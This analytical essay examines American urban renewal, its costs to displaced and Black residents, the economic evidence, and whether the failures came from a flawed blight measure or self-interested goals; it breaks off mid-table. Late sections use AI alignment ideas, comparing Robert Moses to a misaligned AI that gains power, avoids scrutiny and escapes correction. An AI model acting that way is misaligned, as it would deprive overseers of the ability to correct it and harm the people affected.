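In 1943 the city councillor George Evans wrote that about 90% of the area's buildings were substandard, and so "there would be no social loss if they were all destroyed". Even if his count was right, his conclusion did not follow, because the state of the buildings was not a measure of the lives of the people in them. The Lower Hill had churches, shops and jazz clubs that served Black customers at a time when many businesses elsewhere in the city did not welcome them.

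Black families also had fewer places to go, because landlords and sellers in many white neighbourhoods turned them away. In the Connecticut surveys of the 1940s, Black families paid the same rents as white families for much worse homes. A displaced Black family could therefore expect to get less for its money than a white family with the same income. George Hartman notes that Chester Hartman also found that non-white families who had to move faced special difficulties.

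The psychiatrist Mindy Fullilove, who studied the Hill decades later, used the term "root shock" for what happens to people when they lose their neighbourhood. In a passage that Slater quotes, she argues that even rebuilding the neighbourhood exactly would not work, because the people would no longer be in their old places among one another. If she is right, an agency could fully meet the 1949 Act's rehousing standard, giving people sound, affordable homes within reach of their jobs, and still not make up for what they had lost.

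### Was the West End unusual?

Much of the case against clearance rests on one close-knit district, and residents elsewhere may have had less to lose. Lindquist and Barresi (1970), in *Ghetto Residents and Urban Politics*, tested this in Akron, Ohio, where a renewal project was about to displace 1,465 households. In 1967 interviewers asked 785 of these households to respond to ten statements about urban renewal. On the resulting scale, 46% had a positive attitude, 28% moderate and 26% negative. Black and white residents gave almost the same answers.

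This seriously challenges the assumption that residents always oppose renewal. However, most of the statements were about the programme in general, such as whether it would make Akron a better place to live. A tenant could agree with that and still dread having to move. The sample was also not random, although it covered more than half of the households.

Akron's project area was also a very different place. About 42% of the respondents lived alone, 72% had their close friends outside the neighbourhood, and 86% said the same of their relatives. Among renters, 49% were positive, compared with 38% of owners. Among people who often exchanged favours with neighbours, 38% were positive, compared with 48% of those who never did. That fits with what Fried found in Boston, but only 83 people often exchanged favours, so the difference could be due to chance. Lindquist and Barresi concluded that the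 Boston researchers were probably right about the West End and that others were wrong to apply their findings to every renewal area. An agency could not have used a blight score to distinguish a close-knit district from one where residents had few local ties, because the plumbing could be the same in both.

In a 1966 study that George Hartman summarises, Thursz found that many people displaced from Southwest Washington, D.C., had disliked moving but were generally pleased with their much better surroundings. After five years, over half felt they belonged in their new neighbourhood and most wanted to stay, though many still missed the old one.

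The best evidence that good housing improves people's lives comes from Baltimore. In *The Housing Environment and Family Life* (1962), Daniel Wilner and colleagues spent roughly three years comparing about 300 Black families who moved from slum housing into a new public housing project with about 300 similar families who stayed behind. Once the movers had settled in, their children and younger adults were ill less often, and the families had fewer accidents at home. The movers' children did no better on school tests but moved up a grade more regularly.

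Bad housing, then, could do real harm, and the public health reformers had good reason to measure it. But the Baltimore families had moved into new homes with subsidised rents, whereas most West End families had to look for a private flat and pay more for it, while the city replaced their old homes with luxury towers. Wilner's results are a good argument for building decent low-rent housing, which Boston had dropped from its plan.

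## Did cities gain, and who bore the losses?

The West End was one of more than 2,100 projects, so it cannot show whether the programme as a whole benefited cities. Collins and Shester report from the federal records that by June 1966 agencies had cleared or planned to clear over 400,000 dwellings, and that about 54% of the more than 300,000 families who had to move were nonwhite. In the 458 cities they studied, the nonwhite share of the population in 1950 averaged about 9%, although that average weights all cities equally, regardless of population.

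The agencies planned to use about 35% of the land for housing. They set aside 27% for streets and other public rights of way, 15% for industry, 13% for commerce and 11% for public or semi-public uses. Some of the new housing was denser than the old, so the share of land does not measure how many homes the agencies replaced. Even so, 35% is low for a programme whose stated goal was a decent home for every family.

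### City incomes and property values

Comparing cities that did a lot of renewal with cities that did little could easily mislead. Renewal would seem harmful if declining cities applied for more grants, and helpful if more applications came from cities where developers were already eager to build.

Collins and Shester got around this by using the accidental timing of state laws. Before a city could take part, its state had to let local agencies take property for private redevelopment. Most states in the Northeast and Midwest passed such a law within a year or two of the 1949 Act, but Texas waited until 1957 and Utah until 1965. Civic leaders in Dallas had welcomed the 1949 Act but could do little until Texas passed its law. Courts in Georgia, Florida and South Carolina caused further delays by reading the "public use" of seized land narrowly. New funding stopped everywhere in 1974, so cities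 in states that acted late had fewer years to apply. Each extra year of eligibility brought a city about $10 more in grants per resident.

The study covers cities that had at least 25,000 people in both 1950 and 1980. It estimates the effect of renewal using only the part of each city's funding predicted by the date of the state law, an instrumental variable method. It also adjusts for region and 1950 city characteristics, including income, housing, schooling and racial make-up. The table shows the estimated effect in 1980 of an extra $100 in grants per resident. The ranges are rough 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

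| Outcome in 1980 | Estimated change | Rough range |
|---|---|---|
| Median property value | +6.9% | 0 to +14% |
| Median family income | +2.4% | 0 to +5% |
| Population | +9% | −2% to +20% |
| Number of homes | +11% | 0 to +21% |
| Families in poverty | −0.6 points | −1.6 to +0.4 points |

The median city received $122 per resident, so these effects are sizeable if the estimates are right. The income gain was still visible in 2000, which suggests it was more than a temporary building boom. But the ranges are wide, and urban renewal may have had no effect on poverty or even increased it slightly.

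The method works only if the date of the law affected cities solely through renewal. If late states had weaker economies for other reasons, the estimates would overstate the gains from renewal. Collins and Shester therefore ran the same test on about 1,500 rural counties, where renewal should have made little difference, and found no link between the date of the law and later incomes or property values. This is reassuring, though it can't rule out the effect of some other state policy that affected only cities. The results also held when they adjusted for state aid to cities, political conservatism, public housing and other federal programmes.

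The estimated gains depend on the instrument. Without it, cities with more renewal money had slightly lower incomes and property values in 1980 than similar cities with less. Collins and Shester attribute this to cities in trouble seeking more money. That is plausible, but a reader who doubts the instrument has little reason to believe in the gains.

Most of the variation in the laws was in the South and West, so the evidence is weaker for the Northeast and Midwest, which include Boston and Pittsburgh. The estimates for those two regions alone were about as large but too imprecise to be convincing. The gains also largely disappeared when Collins and Shester looked at whole counties. Renewal may have drawn business into central cities from the places around them, with little gain for the wider area.

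### How an average can rise while the poorest lose

Collins and Shester concluded that urban renewal had a "far less dismal legacy" than its reputation suggests. They added that this did not make the costs to displaced residents and small businesses unimportant, or show that the programme was the best way to help cities. They also noted that property values would not reflect what displaced people had lost.

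A city can gain while its poorest residents lose. In a hypothetical city of ten households, eight earn $5,000 a year and two earn $2,500. A clearance project brings new business to the centre, and the eight now earn $5,200. The other two still earn $2,500, but the project has demolished their building, and their rent rises from $41 to $71 a month, the same change as in the median rent of displaced West End families.

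| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average income in the city | $4,500 | $4,660 |
| Median income in the city | $5,000 | $5,200 |
| Income of each poor household | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| Yearly rent of each poor household | $492 | $852 |
| What each poor household has left | $2,008 | $1,648 |

Average income rises by nearly 4%, and so does the median. Each poor household has $360 less to live on, a cut of about 18%, but neither income figure reflects this loss. The higher rents might also push up property values, which would look like a second success.

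In this city the eight gain $1,600 between them and the two lose $720. The winners could cover the rent increase and still gain. But someone would have to make them pay, and the average would be the same whether they did or not. The sums also leave out everything the two households lost besides money.

City figures can also mislead because average income rises when poor people leave. If the two poor households had moved out of the city, the average income of those who remained would have been $5,200, almost 16% above the old average, and more than two-thirds of that rise would have come from the move alone. Collins and Shester tested for this and found no sign that renewal had raised the average schooling of a city's adults or reduced the Black share of its population, as it probably would have if it had mainly driven poor people out. When they adjusted for both, the estimated gains became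 slightly larger. Their result is therefore unlikely to come from poor families leaving the city, but it is compatible with poor families staying and paying more.

### Inside the cleared neighbourhoods

*The long-run implications of slum clearance* (LaVoice, 2024) studied how neighbourhoods changed to find out who lived in the renewed districts afterwards. Nobody had kept a systematic record of where the projects were. LaVoice used agency reports, aerial photographs and project plans to map about 200 of them in 28 large cities, all funded before 1965, as a working paper of the same title explains (LaVoice, 2019). The maps could then be matched with census figures from 1940 to 2000.

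Some of the demolition was hard to justify even by the officials' own classification. They classed about 82% of the dwellings they demolished as substandard. If that share held across the more than 400,000 dwellings in the national count, agencies cleared or meant to clear over 70,000 homes that were not classed as substandard.

Renewed neighbourhoods had been poorer and more run-down than others to begin with, so LaVoice mainly compared them with similar poor neighbourhoods in cities that took little part in the programme, often because of the late state laws that Collins and Shester used. Renewed neighbourhoods ended up with 12% fewer homes for their area and 13% fewer people than the comparison neighbourhoods. Their median rents were about 24% higher, their median incomes were about 16% higher, and the Black share of their population was 5 percentage points lower.

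The effects depended heavily on how the land was used. Where most of it went to housing, the number of homes did not clearly fall, though rents still rose by about 18%. Where most of it went to other uses, such as offices or roads, the number of homes fell by about 21% and rents rose by 36%.

These figures describe places, so a neighbourhood's median income can rise by a sixth without any of its former residents earning more, if better-off people replace them. LaVoice thinks this is largely what happened, since incomes rose only in the second decade, when developers had finished most of the new buildings. The income difference then faded. The figures also cover whole census tracts, even when a project took up only part of one, so the change on the cleared blocks was probably greater.

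A second comparison, within each city, suggests that people outside the projects also paid higher rents. For each renewed neighbourhood, LaVoice combined several untouched ones in the same city into a close statistical match. Rents in the match rose about as much as in the renewed neighbourhood. Renewed neighbourhoods had become more expensive than poor neighbourhoods in other cities, so the similar rise probably means that untouched ones nearby became more expensive too, not that renewal had no effect on rents. The likely reason is that displaced families were competing for the remaining cheap housing.

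LaVoice uses an economic model to work out what this meant for poor households. In the model, a renewal project improves the cheaper of two neighbourhoods but removes some of its homes, and both changes raise its rent. If the improvement is large, people move in from the better neighbourhood, and many households gain. If the loss of homes has the larger effect, people move out and bid up rents elsewhere, and nearly all low-income households lose. The poorest lose in both cases, because they would have preferred the unimproved neighbourhood at the old rent. Population fell in the renewed districts, which fits the second case.

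That conclusion rests partly on the model's assumptions, since nobody measured how well off these households felt. The model treats each household's income as fixed, so it leaves out any rise in wages like the one Collins and Shester found. It also leaves out the cost of moving and the loss of friends and familiar places. Including higher wages would make these households look better off, while including the harms of moving would make them look worse off. A poor tenant who kept a cheap flat and found a better job in the rebuilt centre could have gained overall, but the model gives little reason to expect that there were many such tenants.

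### Black neighbourhoods and equal blight

The losses also fell unevenly by race. LaVoice found that Black neighbourhoods were twice as likely to be targeted for clearance as white neighbourhoods with similar levels of blight.

In the working paper, LaVoice predicted each neighbourhood's chance of clearance from its housing and economic conditions, leaving out race, and then compared neighbourhoods with similar predictions. Those with a larger Black population were much more likely to have had a project, even among the tenth of neighbourhoods with the highest predicted chance.

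Unemployment, low house values, old buildings and empty homes all helped to predict clearance. Once LaVoice had taken these into account, the share of homes that needed major repairs did not help to predict it, even though bad housing was the official reason for the programme. This does not prove that planners ignored disrepair, because the repair measure depended on a census-taker's judgement and was perhaps the least reliable of the five.

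"Equal blight" means equal on the items in the census, and a local inspector might have seen conditions that the census did not record. To account for a doubling, those unrecorded differences would have to be large and consistently worse in Black neighbourhoods. The figure alone cannot show whether officials chose these districts because of race or because land there was easier to take.

### What happened to people who had to move

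Neither study follows the families who left. A federal survey of families displaced in the summer of 1964 found that 70% had relocated without help from the local agency, according to LaVoice. The economist Winnie van Dijk and colleagues plan to trace where residents of 1950s renewal areas ended up and how long they lived, according to the Russell Sage Foundation. For now, the best long-run evidence comes from other programmes that forced people out of their homes.

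Chile is an unusually good test of what happens when a government provides decent homes in a different place. Between 1979 and 1984 the military government cleared slums in Santiago, the capital, and made their residents owners of new homes with water, electricity and sewers. About a third of the families got a home on or very near the old site. The other two-thirds had to move, mostly to large housing projects on the edge of the city, and had no say in where they went. Both groups got homes of similar size and quality.

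*Sent Away* (Rojas-Ampuero and Carrera, 2025) traced 33,624 people who had been children in these families. The government had decided slum by slum whether to move families, largely on practical grounds such as crowding, flood risk and the difficulty of laying sewers, so the study could compare children from slums that had been equally likely to be moved. As adults, the displaced children earned 10.4% less than those who had stayed and had 0.65 fewer years of schooling. They were about as likely to have a job, but less likely to have one with a contract. Children who were under 13 when they moved had the largest losses in formal earnings.

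By age 60, the average displaced child would have lost about $19,000 in earnings, almost twice the cost of the family's new house. A ministry that counted completed homes would have recorded the same success for both groups. In a survey after 1985, long before the earnings losses had built up, displaced residents said their homes were better than before but their neighbourhoods were worse, with fewer jobs and poorer access to transport, schools and health care.

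Rojas-Ampuero and Carrera linked nearly two-thirds of the earnings gap to particular changes. Distance from the old home and from the city centre accounted for about 22% of the gap, and the size of the new project and the value of the home for about 32%. Another 10% was associated with the break-up of communities, since the residents of some slums were divided among several projects. The exact shares are uncertain because these changes tended to occur together. Later events support the importance of distance, however, since a new underground station near a project reduced the displaced children's remaining earnings loss by 20% to 40%.

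The Chilean study compares children whose families were moved away with children whose families were rehoused where they lived. It doesn't show that the displaced children were worse off than they would have been if the government had left the slums alone, and some of the gap may reflect benefits to those who stayed on improved sites. The comparison is still useful to planners, who often have to choose between rebuilding where people live and moving them away.

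Adults seem to have suffered too. In a companion paper on the same programme, Rojas-Ampuero and Carrera (2025) found that displacement shortened adults' lives by about 2.5 years and lowered long-term earnings by 18% among those who reached 65.

The closest American evidence is about the interstate highways, which went through many of the same kinds of districts in the same years. *Displacement and Infrastructure Provision* (Valenzuela-Casasempere, 2022) matched addresses in the 1950 census to the routes built between 1956 and 1970. It identified about 456,000 people whose homes were on those routes, which is a minimum because many addresses could not be located. It then used death records to compare them with neighbours who had lived 100 to 200 metres from the road.

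The displaced people died about a month younger on average. They were less likely to die in their old neighbourhood but more likely to have stayed in the same city, and they lived in slightly worse areas. People who kept their homes but lived within 100 metres of the new road also lost about a month of life, so a count of demolished homes would have missed some of the people the roads harmed.

A month is much shorter than the 2.5 years in Chile. Part of the difference may be real, since displaced Americans could choose where to go and Chileans could not. But the American records mostly cover people who died at 65 or older between 1988 and 2007, so they miss anyone who died soon after losing a home. Some residents had also moved away between the census and the demolition, and Valenzuela-Casasempere calculates that the true effect could therefore be up to about three times as large.

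Surprisingly, the shorter lives showed up mostly among white residents, although the highways disproportionately hit Black neighbourhoods. Black residents who died before 65 would not appear in the records, which might explain part of this, but the study does not settle the matter.

The study does offer some evidence that relocation help works. At first, displaced tenants got nothing towards the cost of moving. During the 1960s, states began to offer relocation payments of up to $200, and the average in 1967 was $110. For people displaced after their state had passed such a law, the effect of displacement on length of life disappeared. Payments this small are unlikely to be the whole explanation, and the federal rules behind many of these schemes also required states to offer advice on finding a home. Still, Valenzuela-Casasempere estimates that each dollar of payments produced roughly $13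 in benefits from longer lives. Policymakers had left such help out of the original highway law largely because they feared the cost.

### Why some children gained by leaving public housing

Other research seems to point the opposite way. From the 1990s, American cities demolished many large public housing projects under a federal programme called HOPE VI. *The children of HOPE VI demolitions* (Haltiwanger, Kutzbach and colleagues, 2024), a national study, found that children from the demolished projects earned more as young adults, and that better access to jobs was an important reason. *Moved to Vote* (Chyn and Haggag, 2019) studied children whose families left demolished projects with housing vouchers, which pay part of the rent on a private home. As adults, they were 12% more likely to vote than similar children whose buildings were not demolished.

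The Moving to Opportunity experiment gave vouchers to randomly chosen families in public housing. Children who were young when they moved did better at work as adults, while older children showed no clear effect. LaVoice discusses these findings and why they do not contradict the case against slum clearance.

The children in these studies were leaving public housing projects, which were very different from the districts that renewal cleared. Growing up in a public housing neighbourhood seems to have held poor children back. A paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Public housing and economic opportunity* (2025) found that they were less likely to move up the income scale. Many of the cleared districts were poor too, but residents often did not think of them as slums and had strong ties there. A child had more to gain from leaving an isolated housing project than from leaving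 a neighbourhood with family and shops close by.

The families also moved on different terms. A voucher kept paying part of the rent after the move, which made it easier to live somewhere with better jobs and schools. Most families displaced by renewal had to find their own homes while clearance made cheap housing scarcer. In Chile the government paid for most of the new home, but it sent families into large, remote housing projects, much like the places the American children were leaving. On this evidence, a forced move can help a child or do lasting harm, depending on what the family leaves behind, where it can afford to go and how much help it gets.

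Rebuilding on the site can help children as well. According to Business Report's *Study: Mixed-income housing pays off, just not right away*, those who grew up in neighbourhoods rebuilt under HOPE VI earned about 16% more as adults, while the earnings of adults in subsidised homes changed little. The research it describes attributes the benefit more to closer contact with surrounding communities than to the new buildings.

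Even these demolitions left some households worse off once the wider housing market had adjusted. In Chicago, clearing public housing attracted richer residents to the surrounding areas and changed rents across the city. Chicago Booth's *Razing Public Housing Led to Gentrification* reports a study that expressed the effects in yearly housing costs. Rich households gained the equivalent of $230 a year and poorer white households gained $113, while Hispanic households lost $41 and Black households lost $75.

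## Was the fault in the measure or in who set the goal?

Clearance often benefited cities and better-off residents, while the people who had to move lost out. One explanation is that planners meant well but relied on a poor measure, so they demolished districts without noticing what was good about them. Another is that the people in charge wanted something other than decent homes, such as higher tax revenue, a busier downtown or fewer Black residents, and used the measure to justify clearing the land. A better measure could fix the first problem, but it wouldn't change what officials wanted the land for.

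### Scott's account of failed plans

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), James C. Scott argued that grand plans fail because planners see too little of what they are changing. He began with German foresters of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, who planted large forests of a single species. DeLong's *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots* (1999) explains that the owners made good money for the first century or so. But the foresters had cleared away underbrush and rotting wood that helped feed the soil, and pests and storms could easily ruin a forest whose trees were all the same species and age.

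Scott saw the same pattern in Soviet collective farms, in Brazil's planned capital, Brasília, and in Tanzania's campaign of 1973 to 1976 to move five million farmers and their families into new villages. In each case, officials imposed a simple plan and ignored the practical knowledge people had built up through long experience, which Scott called metis. A West End landlord who knew which tenants would pay late but pay in the end had this kind of knowledge.

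Simplification alone does not cause a disaster, in Scott's view. In a passage that the writer Eliason quotes, he argued that a "full-fledged disaster" needs four things together:

1. The state simplifies society so that it can count and manage it.
2. Planners have a "high-modernist" ideology, an extreme confidence that science and rational design can remake society.
3. An authoritarian state is willing and able to force the plan through.
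4. Civil society is too weak to resist.

Critics reply that Scott picked failures as his examples. DeLong asks why he opened with German forestry when he could have chosen England's agricultural revolution, in which farmers learned from systematic experiments how to rotate crops and keep the soil productive. Alexander (2017), in *Book Review*, points out that by Scott's own admission people in the old, unplanned cities often died young, partly because they lacked sewers, and that scientific farming has saved millions of lives. He also cites Japan's Meiji Restoration as a counterexample, since it changed much of society at once and was very successful.

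The criticism is fair, because a collection of failures cannot show how often such plans fail. But Scott had conceded part of the point. In a passage quoted in Isegoria's *High Modernism* (2014), he says the state's simplifications are as vital to people's welfare and freedom as to a despot's designs. In the Connecticut housing surveys, for example, the scores that helped to condemn a block also exposed how much worse Black families' homes were at the same rent. The political scientist Henry Farrell, in Programmable Mutter's *High Modernism made our world*, thinks the weakness of Scott's book is that it offers no convincing alternative. He notes that hardly anyone wants to go back to a society run on peasant knowledge.

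Scott's conditions fit urban renewal only in part. American planners simplified the places they planned and were very confident, but the country had elections, courts and a free press. But inside a condemned district, the agency could take every building, and most residents had little political influence. *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (Farrell and Fourcade, 2023) observes that democracies were in theory more open to complaints about such schemes but often ignored them, especially those from marginalised groups. This may be why renewal could devastate particular neighbourhoods without becoming a national catastrophe.

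Some of Scott's examples suggest that the goal was at fault as well as the measure. Soviet collective farms were bad at producing food, but DeLong quotes Scott's remark that they gave the state an effective way to control what farmers grew and to take their grain. More accurate harvest figures would not have persuaded Stalin to give that up.

### What the subsidy rewarded

Before asking what officials privately wanted, it helps to work out what they had a financial reason to do. In the 1949 Act, the U.S. Congress limited federal grants to two-thirds of the net cost of a city's projects. Net cost was what the agency spent, mainly on buying and clearing the site, minus what the land was worth when the agency sold or leased it:

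federal grant = ⅔ × (cost of buying and clearing − land sales)

The city covered the remaining third, in cash or by providing things like parks and schools that served the site.

Suppose an agency spends $3 million to buy and clear a district that used to yield $80,000 a year in property tax. The agency can sell the land for luxury flats or, at a much lower price, for low-rent homes. The figures are invented, but the shares follow the Act.

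| | Luxury flats | Low-rent homes |
|---|---|---|
| Buying and clearing the site | $3,000,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Land sales | $1,200,000 | $300,000 |
| Net cost | $1,800,000 | $2,700,000 |
| Federal share | $1,200,000 | $1,800,000 |
| City's share | $600,000 | $900,000 |
| Yearly property tax afterwards | $200,000 | $80,000 |
| Extra tax each year | $120,000 | $0 |

Choosing luxury flats saves the city $300,000 at the start. The extra tax then repays the city's share in five years, not counting interest. With low-rent homes, the city never gets its money back through property tax.

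The grant formula reduces what the city loses by choosing low-rent homes. Land for them sells for $900,000 less than land for luxury flats, and the federal government covers $600,000 of the difference. Tax revenue is the stronger incentive to build luxury flats, because the city pays only a third of the loss on the land but local government keeps all the new revenue. Without the grant, the luxury project would take 15 years to pay for itself, and a cautious city might not attempt it.

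The rules favoured clearance more directly. Congress barred these grants for projects on open land, so cities could not use them to prepare empty sites for new homes, even though this would have added housing without displacing anyone. Later amendments allowed money for rehabilitation, but Lehman (1965) noted in *Thinking Small About Urban Renewal* that cities could still get far more for large-scale clearance than for any other approach.

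The formula also left out most of what residents lost. The median rent for displaced West End families rose by $30 a month. If the project displaces 500 families and each pays that much more, together they pay an extra $180,000 a year, which is more than the city's $120,000 in new tax. Some of the higher rent may buy better housing, but none of it counts as a cost of the project. According to the encyclopedia article *Urban Redevelopment*, only 0.5% of federal spending on urban renewal from 1949 to 1964 went to relocating families.

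A kind official and a cynical one would both face these sums, so the subsidy could steer a city towards luxury towers even if nobody at city hall wanted to get rid of the poor.

### The interests behind renewal

Some officials and business leaders did have other aims, and they were fairly open about the commercial ones. *Enter the Housing Industry, Stage Right* (von Hoffman 2008) describes how downtown businessmen, property investors and their political allies feared that the middle class was leaving for the suburbs and taking the city's tax revenue with it. The businessmen and their allies cared most about the downtown and the areas next to it. Social workers and housing reformers also supported redevelopment, but they worried more about poor neighbourhoods and usually wanted public housing.

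Congress wrote some of the commercial aims into the law. Before a city could get aid, its governing body had to find that its plans gave private enterprise "maximum opportunity" to redevelop the land, consistent with the city's needs. An agency that sold a cleared site to a private developer was therefore doing something Congress had asked for, though Congress also wanted decent homes.

The property industry only partly designed the programme for itself. Its trade associations first endorsed slum clearance, then turned against it when they realised that any such law would also fund public housing. They campaigned instead for cities to enforce building codes and repair old homes, and von Hoffman argues that they virtually wrote the Housing Act of 1954, which made this part of "urban renewal". He rejects Marc Weiss's earlier account that the industry had embraced the 1949 Act and that the 1954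 Act did little more than change the programme's name. The industry's fierce opposition in 1949 supports von Hoffman about the 1949 Act. Still, developers could benefit from the law without having written it, because local agencies decided what to do with the land. In Boston, for example, the agency dropped the low-rent housing and kept the luxury flats.

Lehman thought people in the renewal business did not agree on what they were trying to achieve. They had plenty of slogans about saving homes, he wrote, and answered any criticism with a page of slum photographs. Such photographs can show what a programme is against, but not where the residents should live afterwards.

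### "Negro clearance"

Officials were much less open about race. According to von Hoffman, prominent white Americans rarely discussed racial conflict in public before the civil rights movement, and they proposed physical remedies for "blight" while ignoring who was moving into and out of a neighbourhood.

In 1959 the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights asked whether cities were using slum clearance for "Negro clearance". Cities were clearing Black districts and replacing them with homes that most Black families could not afford. The Commission had figures by race for 303 projects, which were due to displace about 74,000 nonwhite families and 59,000 white ones. A city could also make segregation worse by picking a small Black area for renewal and forcing its residents into districts that were already mostly Black. The Commission did not find that cities were doing this on purpose, but it saw no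 federal safeguards to stop them.

Some evidence suggests that the discrimination was intentional. In Atlanta, a real estate board's spokesman testified that federal officials had approved about 15 sites for nonwhite housing under a programme for displaced families, and that the city had turned down about 12 because they could not be "politically cleared". According to the publisher ProQuest, many of the files on southern states in an archive on housing discrimination from the mid-1950s to 1965 document the use of slum clearance to undermine school integration. LaVoice found that agencies targeted Black neighbourhoods more often than equally blighted white ones, which is consistent with this evidence but does not prove intent.

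By contrast, Kansas City's agency resolved that homes in its renewal areas would be open to all races. Officials in Lexington, Kentucky, wanted to clear Black families' homes and rebuild for white residents, but gave up because they could not solve the relocation problem. The federal requirement to rehouse people may have helped protect those families despite the officials' intentions.

Federal leaders had some warning of what would happen. Hirsch (2005), in *The Last And Most Difficult Barrier*, found a draft of President Eisenhower's 1954 housing message on which an aide had written that the approach "condone[d] segregation". Hirsch concludes that the administration foresaw the outcome, but that the note cannot show whether Eisenhower wanted segregation or merely accepted it. The message promised to prevent the "misuse of slum clearance programs" against minority families. By then, however,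 housing agency head Albert Cole had demoted Frank Horne, the adviser who had pressed hardest to stop federal money from supporting segregation.

### Aligned with the operator or with society

The same question comes up with AI. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) defines "direct alignment" as a system pursuing goals consistent with its operator's, whether or not this harms anyone else. "Social alignment" means that the system pursues goals consistent with society's, considering the welfare of everyone it affects. The difference is mainly in externalities, which are effects on people who neither agreed to them nor were compensated.

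Korinek and Balwit illustrate the difference between direct and social alignment with the example of Mark, who builds a recommendation system to keep people using a social network. The system also increases political polarisation. In one version, Mark specified the goal too narrowly, did not foresee the polarisation and is dismayed by it. Korinek and Balwit class this as a failure of direct alignment. In another version, Mark learns about the polarisation and carries on. The software and the harm could be the same as in the first version, but the system is now doing what Mark wants, so the failure is one of social alignment.

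If planners sincerely wanted decent homes and the blight score led them to destroy good neighbourhoods, urban renewal was a failure of direct alignment. Korinek and Balwit argue that such a failure can start at any of three steps. The principal may misidentify what it wants, convey it badly, or have an agent that carries it out badly. In that case, the planners conveyed their goal badly, because the penalty points counted missing toilets but not the value of having a grandmother next door. But if a mayor wanted tax revenue and got it from luxury towers, the agency was aligned with the mayor, and the failure was one of social alignment.

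The answer also depends on who counts as the operator. Boston's West End project failed by the standard Congress had set but succeeded for anyone at city hall who wanted richer taxpayers near the centre. An AI system that ranked districts for a city could likewise satisfy the mayor's office and fail the legislature that paid for it. Farrell and Fourcade similarly argue that technology companies' business priorities determine what their algorithms maximise.

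Mark's two reactions suggest that we can tell the failures apart by looking at what officials did once they knew about the harm. In Chicago, the planning commission's staff reported in 1956 that segregation made it hard to find decent housing for displaced Black families, and that clearance was spreading the ghetto. They recommended either building public housing in outlying areas and on vacant land or passing a law against racial discrimination in housing. Lehman recalled that some twenty staff, including the director of planning, resigned within months, and that the city's planners then officially ignored the subject until 1964. He does not say why the staff left. But Chicago had better information than the blight score provided, and made little use of it.

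Officials could have carried on without wanting the harm. The housing expert Charles Abrams, whom Lehman quotes, thought reformers who had spent years winning over the press and public found it very hard to admit that the whole approach was wrong. Embarrassment could therefore lead a sincere planner to behave much like the second Mark.

The evidence suggests that the measure and the goal were both at fault, at different stages. The public health reformers who designed the penalty points seem to have cared about housing, but their method missed much of what residents valued. Aims other than improving housing better explain which districts cities chose and what they built there. Boston, for example, had picked the West End before it scored the homes.

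### Robert Moses as a misaligned agent

Scott names Robert Moses, who built many of New York's parks and roads and chaired its slum clearance committee, among the leading high modernists (the passage appears in Innovation Patterns' *04 26 2016 macro scale*, 2016). Some people who write about AI safety compare Moses to a misaligned AI. They describe him as clever, broadly well-meaning and good at working within the system. In their account, he did useful things partly because they brought him power, then used that power in ways that helped some people and harmed many others. They use the comparison to show that even a fairly reasonable agent can turn out badly if nobody can correct it.

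One objection is that Moses began with good intentions and that his parks helped most New Yorkers. On this view, much of the trouble came later, when he had too much work and too little contact with the people he was building for. He would not delegate, and he cut himself off from anyone who might question him. With more time, he might have learned that steps at a park entrance are hard for a mother with a pushchair. An AI system could run more copies of itself, so it need not be short of time as he was.

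The objection is a good one for the park steps but weaker for slum clearance. New York City's slum clearance committee, under Moses, obtained a conditional waiver from the federal requirement to report the race of the people it was displacing, and Moses declined to testify when the Commission on Civil Rights held hearings in the city. The Commission questioned whether New York's anti-discrimination laws justified giving up these statistics. Extra copies of an AI system would help an agency that was too busy to read residents' complaints, but not one that had decided not to collect the information.

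The comparison also raises the possibility that an agent starts with the principal's goal but later pursues its own power, even though the measure was adequate and the principal meant well. If that happened with Moses, New York needed a way to remove him more than a better survey.

### What a better measure can fix

If Boston's officials sincerely wanted to improve West Enders' lives, a fuller survey could have changed their plans. It could have counted low rents as a benefit and recorded which families relied on nearby relatives or the hospital. Officials might then have repaired most of the buildings and replaced only the worst. An AI system could make such a survey much cheaper, which would help an agency with good intentions.

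If the officials wanted the land for richer taxpayers, the same survey would have made little difference. They could have ignored it, given its new items little weight or found another reason to clear the district. A more sophisticated score might even have helped them, because residents would have found it harder to dispute. Changing the outcome would have required either changing the incentives, for example by making the project pay for residents' higher rents, or giving residents or the courts the power to stop it.

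Measurement can still help to expose a bad goal. The Commission could ask about "Negro clearance" only because most cities had reported the race of displaced families. LaVoice needed census records of neighbourhood conditions to compare equally blighted areas. These figures are most useful when someone other than the agency collects them, because an agency with something to hide has good reason to ask for a waiver.

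## Does giving residents a say produce better results?

American reformers in the 1960s wanted residents to have some power over renewal plans, and aid agencies have since spent billions of dollars involving villagers in public projects. Whether this works depends on the goal. Giving residents a say might change what gets built or who benefits. Even if it changes neither, it might leave people happier with the decision. It might also change who holds power after the project ends. The best experiments have found some of these effects without the others, though supporters often expect all of them.

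### From advisory committees to Model Cities

The 1949 Act required a public hearing, and from 1954 a city that wanted renewal money also had to show federal officials how it involved its citizens. Many cities set up an advisory committee. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) reports that housing officials invited members of the social elite to join and then used the meetings to win them over. Federal guidelines listed "public relations" among the committees' functions. Some committees had a subcommittee that was supposed to protect Black residents' rights, but in practice cities mostly used its name to promote their plans.

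The planner Paul Davidoff wanted residents to have their own experts. In *Advocacy and Pluralism in Planning* (1965), he denied that planners were only neutral technicians and urged them to take part in politics as advocates, helping to produce several rival plans for residents and officials to choose between. According to Planners Network's *Advocacy and Community Planning* (2007), he was challenging a profession that had justified urban renewal's destruction of "slums" and sided with powerful property interests. A planner working for the West Enders, for example, could have drawn up a plan that kept the 771 dwellings that met the standard, so that Boston had two plans to compare.

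The federal government tried again with Model Cities, a programme begun in 1966 to rebuild poor neighbourhoods and improve their services. An earlier anti-poverty programme had called for "maximum feasible participation", and in a few cities residents had used this to win real power. Arnstein thought officials at HUD, the federal housing department, were determined to take that power back. The law they drafted sent all the money through city hall and gave the city council a final veto. HUD required only that residents have "clear and direct access to the decision-making process", and many mayors took this to mean another advisory committee.

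In 1968 HUD staff found that some residents were going to three to five meetings a week without knowing their rights, such as the right to refuse help from city technicians they distrusted.

### Arnstein's ladder

Arnstein, who had worked on citizen participation at HUD, thought the term covered too many different things. She ranked them on an eight-rung ladder by how much power residents had over the result.

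| Rung | What residents can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Run a programme themselves | A development corporation in Cleveland led by Black community organisations |
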